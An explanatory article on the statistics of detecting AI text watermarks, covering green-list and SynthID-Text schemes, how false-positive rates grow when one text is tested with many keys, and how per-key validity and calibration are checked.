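# Testing one text with several watermark keys: multiple-testing control and the false-positive rate of provenance claims

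## How a text watermark is detected, and why one text may be tested with many keys

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the word choices of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Readers cannot see the pattern, but anyone who holds the secret number used to create it, called the key, can test for it. The test counts how often the text matches the pattern and compares that count with what chance would produce. Text without a watermark occasionally gets a high count by chance. A provider can make these false matches rare, say one text in a hundred for a given key, but many testers have more than one key to try. Someone who tries ten keys on the same unmarked text, each with a 1% chance of a false match, has up to a 10% chance of getting at least one. A reader cannot tell from the claim "this text carries an AI watermark" how many keys the tester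 tried.

### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random number determines which of the likely ones comes next. Watermarking uses choices that make little difference to the reader, such as whether "the weather today was cold and" continues with "overcast" or "grey", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

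The provider's software runs the key and the last few tokens through a hash function, a procedure whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output influences which token is chosen next. Only someone with the key can predict the output, and they can recompute it years later from the text alone, because the text still contains the preceding tokens.

The easiest design to follow is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. As Adobe explains the method, the software uses the preceding context to split the possible tokens pseudo-randomly into a green list and a red list. Every green token gets a small boost to its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. The model then draws a token as usual. Green tokens come up somewhat more often as a result, but the model will usually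 still write a red token where only a red one makes sense. The lists change with the context at each position, so "grey" may be green in one sentence and red in another.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text gets a similar pattern from a knockout tournament. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) describes the steps. The software hashes the key with the recent tokens to get a seed, then uses the seed to compute a value for each token in each layer of the tournament. By default, each value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model draws candidates from its ordinary probabilities, repeats allowed, and the software pairs them off. The candidate with the higher value wins each pair, and a coin toss settles any tie. Suppose there are two layers, which need four candidates, and the model draws "grey", "overcast", "overcast" and "damp". If "grey" and "damp" have the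 value 1 in layer one and "overcast" has 0, "grey" and "damp" win their pairs and meet in layer two. If "damp" has a 1 there and "grey" a 0, the model writes "damp".

This version draws candidates from the model's own probabilities without boosting any token, and over many seeds each token wins about as often as it would be chosen without the watermark. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude, describes this as changing only the source of the randomness.

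### Recomputing the matches: a worked example

A green-list detector needs the text, the key and the tokenizer, but not the prompt or the model. At each position in the text, it hashes the key with the preceding tokens to rebuild the green list, and counts a match if the next token is on that list.

Take a passage with 200 scored tokens, meaning tokens with enough text before them for the detector to rebuild the list, and suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each position. A person who has never heard of the key will land on green about half the time, so chance alone should give around 100 matches. The detector finds 120. If matches in unmarked text behave like tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation of the count is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The passage is therefore (120 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 2.83 standard deviations above the expected count, a figure that statisticians call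 the z-score. Under the normal approximation, chance produces a z-score at least this high about 0.2% of the time, a one-sided probability of about 0.002. (An exact coin-toss calculation gives nearer 0.003. The difference matters only when the result is close to the line.)

In that example, the null hypothesis is that the text was produced without this key, and the expected 100 matches rest on that assumption. Text produced without the key is called unmarked, and it includes the output of other AI systems as well as everything people write. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high as the passage did, here about 0.002. The threshold is the p-value at or below which the detector reports a match. By the exact calculation, a threshold of 0.01 requires at least 117 matches out of 200, and a threshold of 0.001 requires at least 123, so the detector would report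 the passage at the first threshold but not at the second.

The per-key false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the detector flags with one key. If the coin-toss model holds, this rate equals the threshold, or is slightly below it because matches come in whole numbers. People have to check whether a deployed detector achieves that rate on real text, which contains stock phrases and repetitions.

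Power is the probability that the detector flags watermarked text. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. At the 0.01 threshold, the detector then catches about 69% of watermarked passages with 200 scored tokens and about 95% of those with 400. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more watermarks. At 0.001, the detector catches only about 36% of the 200-token passages.

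The probability that a text is marked depends partly on how common marked texts were among those the tester might have picked up, which the tester cannot learn from the text itself. A p-value of 0.002 therefore does not mean a 99.8% chance that the text is marked. Anthropic writes that a tester with the key can assign a probability that Claude generated a text, but this also requires an assumption about how common marked texts were.

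SynthID-Text offers both kinds of score. The mean score is the average of the 0s and 1s over all tokens and layers. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and marked text averages more because winning tokens tend to have 1s. For T tokens, m layers and a false-positive rate of ε, Omidi and colleagues derive a threshold of ½ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) / (2√(mT)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-score. With 400 tokens, 30 layers and a rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.511. The Bayesian score instead estimates the probability that the text is marked. It starts from a prior, the share of marked texts in some labelled collection, and updates it using the values in the text. Users still have to choose a threshold, and researchers usually judge the score by its power at a fixed false-positive rate. In a test with 30 layers and 400-token texts from Google's Gemma-7B model, SynthID-Text with the Bayesian score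 detected 85% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

Some marked text is hard to detect because the tournament often has identical tokens to choose between. If two candidates are different tokens, the winner has the value 1 three times out of four, since it has a 0 only when both candidates do. The winner has a 1 only half the time when both candidates are the same token, as in unmarked text. A model completing the title of Newton's *Principia* has one right answer, so nearly all its candidates are identical and that position adds almost nothing to the score. Anthropic notes that the mark is sparser in factual passages and code for this reason, and that a light proofread of someone's essay may contain too few of Claude's own choices for the mark to be detected. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, since Claude chooses every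 word.

### Who marks text as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, and a Code of Practice sets out how its signatories will do so. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that models launched after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while systems already on the market had until 2 December. Three large providers have text watermarks, but all keep their arrangements largely closed.

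Google was the earliest of them. It published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, built it into the Gemini app and website, and released the code, as The Decoder reported. In October 2026 Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone platform for checking content from Google and its partners. This newest detection tool may not help with text, since Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, says it handles photos, video and audio.

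Anthropic has the widest stated coverage. In early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the newest back to Claude Opus 3. The marks apply worldwide and, for most of these models, also through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if the user changes the sampling settings, which control how randomly words are chosen. Detection is in private preview, open to applications from regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A match means that the text may have been "generated or processed by Claude", which includes a human essay that Claude rewrote.

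OpenAI chose a narrower, phased start. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October 2026, it called text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Rijo (2026) describes the method, called textGrain, in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI said textGrain would reach eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks, and that developers using its API anywhere in the world could switch it on for select models. Only researchers and expert organisations approved case by case can use the detector. OpenAI said it kept the detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

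OpenAI reported that, at a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. One would expect such a fall in any scheme that hashes the preceding tokens. If a scheme hashes the previous four tokens, for example, replacing one word can spoil the match at that word and at the next four tokens.

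Most people cannot run these tests. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, makes this point about Claude and attributes the problem to AI companies' tight control over detectors and keys. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported on 2 December that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal underlies both SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark, was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. Claims about watermarks will therefore come mostly from institutions with special access, often to several detectors.

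### What "an ensemble of keys" can mean

The phrase "ensemble of keys" covers four situations with rather different statistical consequences.

One reason to test a text with several keys is that a single provider may have used several over time. A provider has good reason to replace its key periodically, since anyone who obtains the key can forge the watermark or learn how to remove it. But text generated last year still has last year's pattern, which this year's key will not detect. A detector meant to cover old text must therefore try retired keys as well as the current one, and if the text is undated, it must try all of them. With three retired keys and a current one, that makes four tests per text. Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular and does not discuss replacing it, so an outsider cannot tell how many tests one query to its detector involves now, or will involve in five years.

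A second situation is testing one text with several providers' keys. A match or non-match with Claude's key gives no information about other AI systems, which, as Anthropic points out, would have different keys and perhaps different methods. A fact-checker who wants to know whether any AI wrote an article therefore has to try every provider that will answer. For images, much of this already happens in one place. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), ChatGPT's images carry Google's SynthID mark, and Simons reports that Google's portal recognises marks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as well as its own. For text, the fact-checker will probably collect answers from separate companies, each with its own threshold, and none will know how many others the fact-checker asked.

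Keys can also differ within one provider's service, by model version or by user. Separate keys for each model would let the provider tell which model wrote a text, but they aren't required. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*, models with the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, can share a watermark and a detector if the detector's training examples come from all of them. Separate keys for each user would let a company trace a leaked document to an account. Anthropic rules this out for Claude, whose watermark and key contain nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector does not identify users either, according to Rijo. If a company with 1,000 users tested one unmarked text with every user's key at a 1% false-positive rate, it should expect to match the text falsely to about ten users.

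In these three situations, the text usually carries at most one watermark. The tester does not know which key to look for and therefore tries them all, and each key adds another chance of an accidental match.

In the fourth situation, the provider deliberately embeds several keys in the same text. In SynthID-Text's tournament, for example, if each of 30 layers has its own secret number, every passage carries 30 patterns at once. The mean score still averages all of the values into a single number with a single threshold, so this is one test with one p-value, however many keys went into it. Omidi and colleagues prove that the power of the mean score rises with the number of layers up to a peak, then falls back towards the false-positive rate, because by the late layers all the remaining candidates are the same token and those layers contribute only noise.

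All this depends on the tester choosing the combined score in advance and using no other score. An analyst who computes 30 separate layer scores and reports the highest has run 30 tests.

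## Stating the claim and counting the tests behind it

A match is less surprising when many other results would have led the tester to make the same claim. All the tests that could have led to that claim form a family, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false match among them. A reader needs this rate, rather than the rate for a single key, to know how often this procedure would lead to a false claim about an unmarked text.

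### Which tests belong to a claim

Suppose a fact-checker can test an article with provider A's current key, three keys that A has retired, and one key each from providers B and C. The claim "this text carries A's current mark" has a family of one test, since only a match with the current key could support it. "This text carries a mark from A" has a family of four, because a match with a retired key would also support it. "Some AI system marked this text" has a family of six, because a match with any of the keys would support it.

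If a company traces a leak by testing the text against all 1,000 of its users' keys, the claim "user 417 generated it" has a family of 1,000 tests, because a match with any other user's key would have led the company to accuse that user instead. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) derives, for such schemes, a bound on false positives that rises with the number of keys.

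Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, similarly distinguish two tasks. In presumed-source verification, the tester has a particular source in mind and checks for its mark. In unknown-source detection, the tester looks for a mark from any participating model. They think the second task is the usual one in practice, because an instructor with a student's essay or a conference organiser with a suspicious peer review rarely knows which model to suspect.

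Wang and Li propose reducing the number of tests by having providers agree to embed the same watermark under one shared key. A single test would then cover the claim "some participating system marked this text", but a leak of the key would expose every participant's watermark.

Anyone judging the accusation against user 417 has to ask whether the company chose that key before or after seeing the results, because the wording of the claim does not reveal this. If the company already suspected user 417, wrote the number down and tested only that key, the family is one test, and a p-value of 0.002 is fairly strong evidence against the text being unmarked. If it tested all 1,000 keys and reported user 417 because that key gave the lowest p-value, the same 0.002 is close to worthless, since about two keys in 1,000 would do that well on any unmarked document.

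The family can include tests that nobody ran. If a fact-checker tries up to six keys and stops at the first match, all six tests count even when the first key matches, because she would have tried the others if it had not. Over many unmarked articles, she will make a false claim as often as someone who always runs all six. The family can also include tests run by other people. If three newsrooms each ask a different provider about the same article and only the one with a match publishes, the result its readers see was selected from three tests.

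Deciding which tests belong in the family takes some judgement, and a tester who wants a small family can narrow the claim after seeing the results. Writing down the claim and the list of keys before testing prevents this.

### How the error rate grows with the number of keys

Suppose a tester checks 10,000 unmarked texts against ten keys, with a threshold of 1% for each key, and each key falsely matches 100 texts. The family-wise error rate, which is the share of texts with at least one false match, depends on how much those ten groups of 100 overlap. If every key matched the same 100 texts, the rate would be 1%, the same as for a single key. If no text matched two keys, 1,000 texts would have a false match, and the rate would be 10%. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), an online statistics notebook, gives the general range for m tests, each with a false-positive rate of α,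 as between α and mα.

Watermark keys should fall near the top of this range. The hash function gives each key its own unrelated pattern, so an unmarked text's score with one key should say nothing about its score with another. If the tests are independent in this way, the text escapes a false match with one key with probability 1 − a, where a is the threshold. It escapes with all K keys with probability (1 − a)^K. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

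1 − (1 − a)^K.

For ten keys at 1%, this comes to 9.6%, or about 956 of the 10,000 texts.

The upper limit of K × a holds even when the tests are not independent. Adding up the texts that each key falsely matches counts a text twice if it matches two keys, so the total may be too high but cannot be too low. When the thresholds differ, the same argument gives their sum as the limit. A fact-checker who consults three providers with thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 5% has a family-wise error rate of at most 6.1%, and 5 percentage points of that limit come from the provider with the loosest threshold.

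| Threshold for each key (a) | Keys tested (K) | Family-wise error rate if tests are independent | Upper limit under any dependence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | 3 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 30% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |

Testing 100 keys at 1% each or a million keys at one in a million each gives a 63% chance of at least one false match, because K × a is 1 in both cases. An unmarked text then gets one false match on average, though some texts get several and others none. The chance of a false match depends on the product of K and a, so "they tried 1,000 keys" is a weak objection by itself. At one in a million per key, 1,000 tests are ten times less likely to produce a false match than a single test at 1%.

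The strict threshold makes marked passages harder to detect. In the earlier example, where the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%, a threshold of one in a million would catch fewer than 3% of marked passages with 200 scored tokens, but about 94% of those with 1,000. Large families of tests are therefore much easier to handle when the texts are long.

### Searches hidden inside one detector

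A detector that takes one key and returns one answer may run thousands of tests that the user never sees. Its stated false-positive rate holds only if the designer accounted for those tests.

Uncertainty about the tokenizer can add tests, because a detector with the wrong tokenizer recomputes the wrong pattern. Wang and Li found that SynthID-Text detection fell from 100% with the right tokenizer to 0.6% with a wrong one, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A tester who has the key but does not know the model may therefore try several tokenizers. To measure the effect on human-written text, Wang and Li set a 1% threshold for each of six tokenizers and counted a match whenever the score for any tokenizer crossed its threshold. The false-positive rate was between 5.4% and 5.8% for the five watermarking methods they tried, close to the 5.85% that the formula gives for six independent tests. They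 set each threshold on the same texts that they then tested, so each test had a 1% false-positive rate by construction, and the increase came only from trying several tokenizers.

Other detectors search for the highest-scoring stretch of text, which helps when someone has pasted a marked paragraph into a longer document. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2024) introduces WinMax, which computes a z-score for every unbroken run of tokens and keeps the highest. A passage of 200 tokens contains about 20,000 such runs.

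If half the vocabulary is green, eight green tokens in a row have a z-score of (8 − 4) / √2, or 2.83, the same as 120 green tokens out of 200. The probability that eight positions chosen in advance are all green by chance is 1 in 256. But 200 tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least eight heads about 32% of the time. A tester who applied the whole-text threshold to the best window would therefore flag nearly a third of unmarked 200-token passages because of these runs alone, and other windows would add more false positives.

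WinMax does correct for its search. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that the search involves multiple testing, and they set the threshold by comparison with unmarked text instead of reading it off the normal curve. Because the comparison covers the whole search, nobody has to work out how far the overlapping windows depend on each other. The threshold should suit texts similar in kind and length to those used to set it. Length matters because a longer text has more windows, so its highest score tends to be higher.

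*TextSeal* (2026) describes a detector that examines thousands of candidate windows and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This correction requires a trustworthy p-value for each window, and the paper rejects SynthID-Text's Bayesian score partly because it is not a p-value.

A third kind of search is for where the watermark begins. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a fixed key makes a model give the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. In the paper's scheme, the model first writes an opening without a watermark. The software then hashes that opening with the key and the recent tokens, so each new opening leads to a new pattern. The detector is not given the point where the opening ended, so it tries every possible end point,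 recomputes the pattern for each, and keeps the lowest p-value.

This scheme also corrects for its search. The detector converts the lowest p-value, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of end points. This is the inflation formula with p in place of the threshold. The scheme works on the bits that encode each token, 17 per token in the paper's simulations, so a 200-token text with a five-token context has about 3,300 end points. A lowest p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.999, which is no evidence of a watermark, while one in a million becomes about 0.003. The formula assumes the tests are independent, which Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues justify by noting that each candidate opening produces fresh random numbers.

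The watermark can also carry a short message, such as a model version, and the detector then tries every possible message at every end point. The scores for different messages are not independent, because they are shifted copies of one another, so the detector multiplies the p-value by the number of messages before applying the formula. With 16 possible messages, the one-in-a-million result becomes about 0.05. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues estimate that the search for the starting point alone requires about 1.4 times as much marked text.

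The designers of these detectors allowed for their own searches, but they cannot allow for searches that users carry out. A teacher may paste in an essay, get no match, remove the introduction and try again, then submit each paragraph separately. Every submission is another test. Versions that share most of their text tend to give similar results, so the error rate usually grows more slowly than the formula for independent tests implies, but K × a remains the only safe limit without further analysis. Edits make the results less similar. With the four-token hash described earlier, changing ten well-separated words gives new chance outcomes at about 50 positions. Someone determined to get a match could keep rewording an unwatermarked text until one appeared.

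Checking a text repeatedly as it grows is an easier version of this problem, because the earlier words stay fixed. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) develops tests for this setting. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that, on unmarked text, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 and at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000. A tester can therefore check after every token and stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient, without exceeding the stated false-positive rate. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) offers the same protection without storing the full history of scores. The guarantee covers only one key and one growing text, so a tester who rewrites the beginning and starts again, or switches to another key, is running a new test.

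### Hidden comparisons in toolmark examination

A closely related problem arises in forensic science, where the consequences for the people accused are more serious. In *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) considered an examiner checking whether a particular tool cut a wire found at a crime scene. The examiner makes test cuts with the tool, then slides the wire along them under a microscope to find where the fine scratches line up. The examiner reports a single conclusion, but each position along the cut is a separate chance of an accidental match.

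Vanderplas and colleagues counted the comparisons in a simple case, matching a wire 2 mm across to a tool with a 15 mm blade. The wire fits along the blade 7.5 times without overlapping, and the blade has two sides, which makes at least 15 comparisons. A computer that slides a scan of the wire along the blade one pixel at a time, at 0.645 micrometres per pixel, makes about 40,000. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their data, so 40,000 is an upper bound on the number of independent tests.

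They then applied the formula 1 − (1 − e)^n, where n is the number of comparisons and e is the error rate of each. They call e a false discovery rate, but it corresponds to the per-key false-positive rate here. Three earlier studies of similar scratch marks gave values of e from 0.45% to 7.24%, with a pooled rate of 2%. At 2%, ten comparisons give an 18.3% chance of a false match and 100 give 86.7%. By the same formula, the minimum of 15 comparisons gives about 26%, the same as testing a text with 30 keys at 1% each. Even at an error rate of 0.7%, an examiner could make only 14 comparisons before the chance of a false match passed 10%.

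These figures are rough because Vanderplas and colleagues found no error-rate studies of wire cuts and used rates for bullets and firing pins instead. With those rates, the chance of a false match in 15 comparisons ranges from under 7% to about 68%. The bullet and firing-pin examinations may also have involved some searching, in which case treating their rates as rates for a single comparison overstates the problem. But the argument about counting does not depend on the exact value of e.

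Searching a larger database raises the chance of a false match. In 2004, investigators wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Vanderplas and colleagues cite the size of the database as one of the root causes, since a large enough collection will contain unusually close prints from the wrong people. To keep the chance of a false match below 10% in a database of 1,000 entries, the error rate for each comparison has to be about one in 10,000. In a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news release (2024), Vanderplas acknowledged that a bigger search is more likely to include the true source, but added that "you're also more likely to find the wrong match".

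Watermark testers have a large advantage over toolmark examiners because they can calculate a p-value and choose a stricter threshold. An examiner who judges similarity by eye cannot choose an error rate of one in a million. Watermark testers can also count their keys exactly. Vanderplas and colleagues recommend that examiners report how many database entries they searched, how many results came back and how many they examined by hand. An examiner who searches 1,000 entries, asks for the 20 closest and inspects five should report all three numbers. Likewise, a company that tests 1,000 user keys and investigates the three best matches has a family of 1,000 tests, even if its report discusses only three people.

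## Checking the false-positive rate of each key

The upper limit K × a holds only if a is the true false-positive rate for each key. If a provider states a rate of 1% but the true rate is 3%, the chance of a false match across ten keys can be as high as 30%, instead of 10%. Correcting for the number of keys cannot reveal this error, because the correction is based on the assumption that the detectors' p-values are accurate.

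### Repeated word sequences

The coin-toss model treats each position in a text as a separate toss, but repeated phrases violate this assumption. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so if a text repeats a phrase, the detector counts the same match or miss every time.

Suppose an unmarked text has 200 scored tokens, and the formatting of a list in it makes 40 of the 200 positions copies of a single toss. For half of all keys, that toss comes up green and adds 40 matches. The other 160 positions add about 80, so the text typically reaches 120 matches, which gave a p-value of about 0.003 in the earlier example. At a threshold of 1%, the test would flag this text with about 35% of all keys.

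*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin et al., 2023) measured false-positive rates on real text. Earlier studies had used about 500 unmarked texts, too few to estimate rates well below 1% reliably. Fernandez and colleagues cut 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages to 256 tokens and tested each with ten keys, which gave a million results for each setting. Thresholds based on the z-score flagged far more texts than the intended false-positive rate, especially when that rate was low. One short article about a genus of insects had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because its formatting tokens repeated so often.

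They fixed this by replacing the normal approximation with an exact calculation and by scoring each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. The measured false-positive rates then matched the stated ones, except that they were slightly higher in a version that uses no preceding tokens. Anyone testing many keys needs this fix, because keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% across 1,000 keys can require a threshold of one in 100,000 for each key.

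These measurements pooled the results for all ten keys, so they show only that the average false-positive rate was right. The rate for any one key could still have been too high.

### A guarantee for the average key

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a stated false-positive rate of 1% might mean. Under marginal validity, the rate is at most 1% on average over randomly drawn keys. Under conditional validity, it is at most 1% for the particular key in use. In the paper's example, the detector never flags unmarked text with 90% of keys, but flags a tenth of it with the other 10%. The average is 1%, so the detector is marginally valid, but a provider that draws one of the bad keys will have a false-positive rate of 10%, ten times the rate it states.

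Most watermark detectors come with only the marginal guarantee, because it is calculated over a random choice of key. For any fixed text, the detector's designer can show that at most 1% of possible keys would flag it. That would be enough if the provider drew a new key for every text, but in practice it tests a very large number of texts with one key.

*AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) had drawn the same distinction two months earlier, under the names "soundness over the key" and "soundness given a key". It illustrates the distinction with a deliberately naive detector. The key sorts the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. A random key flags any given text about 1% of the time, so the detector is sound over the key. But some keys put the full stop in the first class, and with those keys the detector flags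 most human writing.

Ordinary keys go wrong for the same reason, though less severely. Consider a green-list watermark that hashes only the preceding token. The word "the" comes before a large share of nouns, and each key fixes one green list to follow it. Nearly every English text gets a few extra matches if that list contains many common nouns, and fewer than expected if it contains few. These effects cancel over many keys, but a provider with one key has the same bias in every text it tests. Scoring each token pair only once per text does not help, because the same pairs recur from one text to the next.

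A small bias in a key raises the false-positive rate more in longer texts. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key that raises the expected share of green tokens in unmarked text from 0.5 to 0.505. With 200 scored tokens, this bias adds one extra match on average, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gives about 1.4% under the normal approximation. The rate rises to about 2.2% with 1,000 tokens and 9% with 10,000. With 100,000 tokens, the length of a book, the detector would flag about 80% of unmarked texts.

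### How many keys are bad

Dao and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew 1,000 random keys for each watermark and used 12 text corpora of 10,000 documents each, with every document cut to its first 1,000 tokens. They used one corpus only to set thresholds and tested on the other 11, which included web pages, Wikipedia, Python code, emails, patents and court opinions. The target rate was 1%, and they called a key bad on a corpus if the detector flagged more than 1.5% of its documents. With 10,000 documents, a key with a true rate of 1% should produce about 100 false matches, give or take 10, so it would very rarely reach 150 by chance.

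The table gives the results when each scheme's own formula sets the threshold. Gumbel-max is Aaronson's method, in which the key supplies a random number for each candidate token. TextSeal is a two-key variant of Gumbel-max. GaussMark hides its key in the model's weights and hashes no tokens.

| Scheme | Preceding tokens hashed | Bad keys on ordinary web text | Bad keys on the worst corpus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
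| Green list | 1 | 9.6% | 14.7% (patents) |
| TextSeal | 1 | 9.1% | 14.2% (court opinions) |
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 10.4% | 14.7% (court opinions) |
| GaussMark | none | 2.4% | 17.1% (chat logs) |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% (one group of web pages) |
| textGrain | 4 | 0.0% | 4.5% (the same group) |

The average false-positive rate over the 1,000 keys was at most 1.00% for all six schemes on every corpus, so a researcher who checked only the average would have approved them all.

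The number of preceding tokens explains most of the difference between schemes. Few five-token phrases appear in many documents, so with four preceding tokens no single phrase can shift a key's scores much, except in passages that people copy between documents, such as licence headers in code. Dao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the number of preceding tokens in simplified versions of two schemes. Increasing it from one to four cut the share of bad green-list keys from 11.8% to zero on web text, but only from 8.1% to 1.6% on Python code. With one token, keys that did badly on one corpus also tended to do badly on others (an average correlation of 0.34). This correlation disappeared with four tokens.

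Hashing more tokens means each edited word can spoil more matches. A designer who wants the watermark to survive editing therefore has a reason to hash fewer tokens, even though that design has more bad keys.

These results are fairly reassuring for the two designs closest to what the large providers use, as long as the threshold comes from a formula. Most keys stayed close to the stated false-positive rate on most corpora, though a few textGrain keys had more than twice that rate on several. The textGrain results are somewhat uncertain because Dao and colleagues had to rebuild OpenAI's detector from the company's technical report.

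### Thresholds set on sample texts

A provider can avoid relying on a formula by calibrating the detector, which means running it with the actual key on a collection of unmarked texts and seeing how high they score. If n is the number of texts in the collection, the calibrated p-value of a new text is

(1 + the number of calibration texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 99 of 10,000 calibration texts score at least as high as a new text, the new text has a p-value of about 1%. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. Because the calibration uses the provider's own key, it corrects for that key's biases and gives approximate conditional validity, meaning that the false-positive rate for that key is close to the chosen threshold.

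The promise depends on exchangeability, which for unmarked text means that the new text must be like another draw from the calibration collection. When Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tested it on other pages from C4, almost no key of any scheme was bad. When they tested the same keys on other kinds of text, the worst-corpus share of bad keys rose to between 24% and 26% for the three schemes that hash one token, well above the share without calibration. Calibration corrected each key's bias on web pages, but the key's bias on Python code or parliamentary speeches was different, so the correction could make it worse.

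The failure was far larger for SynthID-Text's Bayesian score. No formula gives the distribution of this score on unmarked text, so calibration is the only way to set its threshold. After calibration on C4 for a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly flagged 34% of Python files on average over the 1,000 keys. The average was about 21% for court opinions, 20% for proceedings of the European Parliament and 11% for emails, but only 0.4% for Wikipedia.

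On most corpora, either every key was bad or practically none was, so replacing the key would not have helped. The problem was the fit between the detector and the kind of text. Changing the score did help. With the formula threshold, the mean score for the same watermark flagged just under 1% of the Python files on average. It detected 97.8% of marked 1,000-token texts, while the Bayesian score detected all of them. That small loss of power seems worthwhile when the result is used to accuse people.

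The providers have not published the details needed to tell whether this affects anyone today. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses a version of the Bayesian detector, because the 2024 *Nature* paper on SynthID-Text concentrated on it, but they could not confirm this. Anthropic has not disclosed which score its detector uses. Either company may calibrate on a much wider range of texts than C4. Someone who relies on a match in source code or legal writing should ask the provider for a false-positive rate measured on that kind of text.

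Calibration also goes out of date. Dao and colleagues calibrated keys on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, using pages from 2013 to 2025. For the schemes that hash one token, the share of bad keys grew steadily with the number of years between calibration and test pages. It grew fastest for the Bayesian score and stayed near the level of sampling noise for the mean score and textGrain. A provider that still tests with a retired key should recalibrate it on recent text if its detector needs calibration.

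*DenMark* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look more encouraging. Its watermark is for diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in flexible order instead of from left to right. The watermark uses the key to favour certain meanings in each short stretch of text. The detector tries 26 lengths for these stretches, calibrates each on 10,000 C4 texts of similar length, and multiplies the lowest p-value by 26. With 100 random keys and a target of 1%, the average false-positive rate was 0.61% for one language model and 0.63% for another. The highest rates for any single key were 0.96% and 0.98%.

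This is consistent with what Dao and colleagues found. Ma and colleagues drew both the calibration texts and the test texts from C4, and in that setting Dao and colleagues also found almost no bad keys. The correction for 26 lengths is also stricter than it needs to be, probably because neighbouring lengths give similar scores, and the extra margin masks differences between keys. A sample of 100 keys can also miss a rare fault, since if 3% of keys were bad, 100 random keys would include none of them about 5% of the time. The results show that calibration can work well for nearly every key on text like the calibration texts, but not whether it would work on court opinions or code.

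### Testing and choosing a key

A provider can test several candidate keys before choosing one. In the 2025 study of rephrasing, Fernandez and colleagues tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer. They ran each key on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters and kept the key whose p-values were closest to uniform, with about 10% below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on. They then checked the false-positive rates of the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

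The first step uses too few texts to reliably detect a doubled false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, a good key should flag about one text in 100, and a key with twice that rate about two. The average p-value differed between keys by a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, and chance alone would produce 0.029 with 100 texts, so most of the apparent differences between candidates were probably noise. The high scores of the selected keys are also weak evidence that they are better, because picking the best of many keys is itself a multiple-testing problem. Most of the selected keys had a p-value of 0.95 or more in the test for uniformity, but the best of 50 equally good keys would be expected to reach about 0.98.

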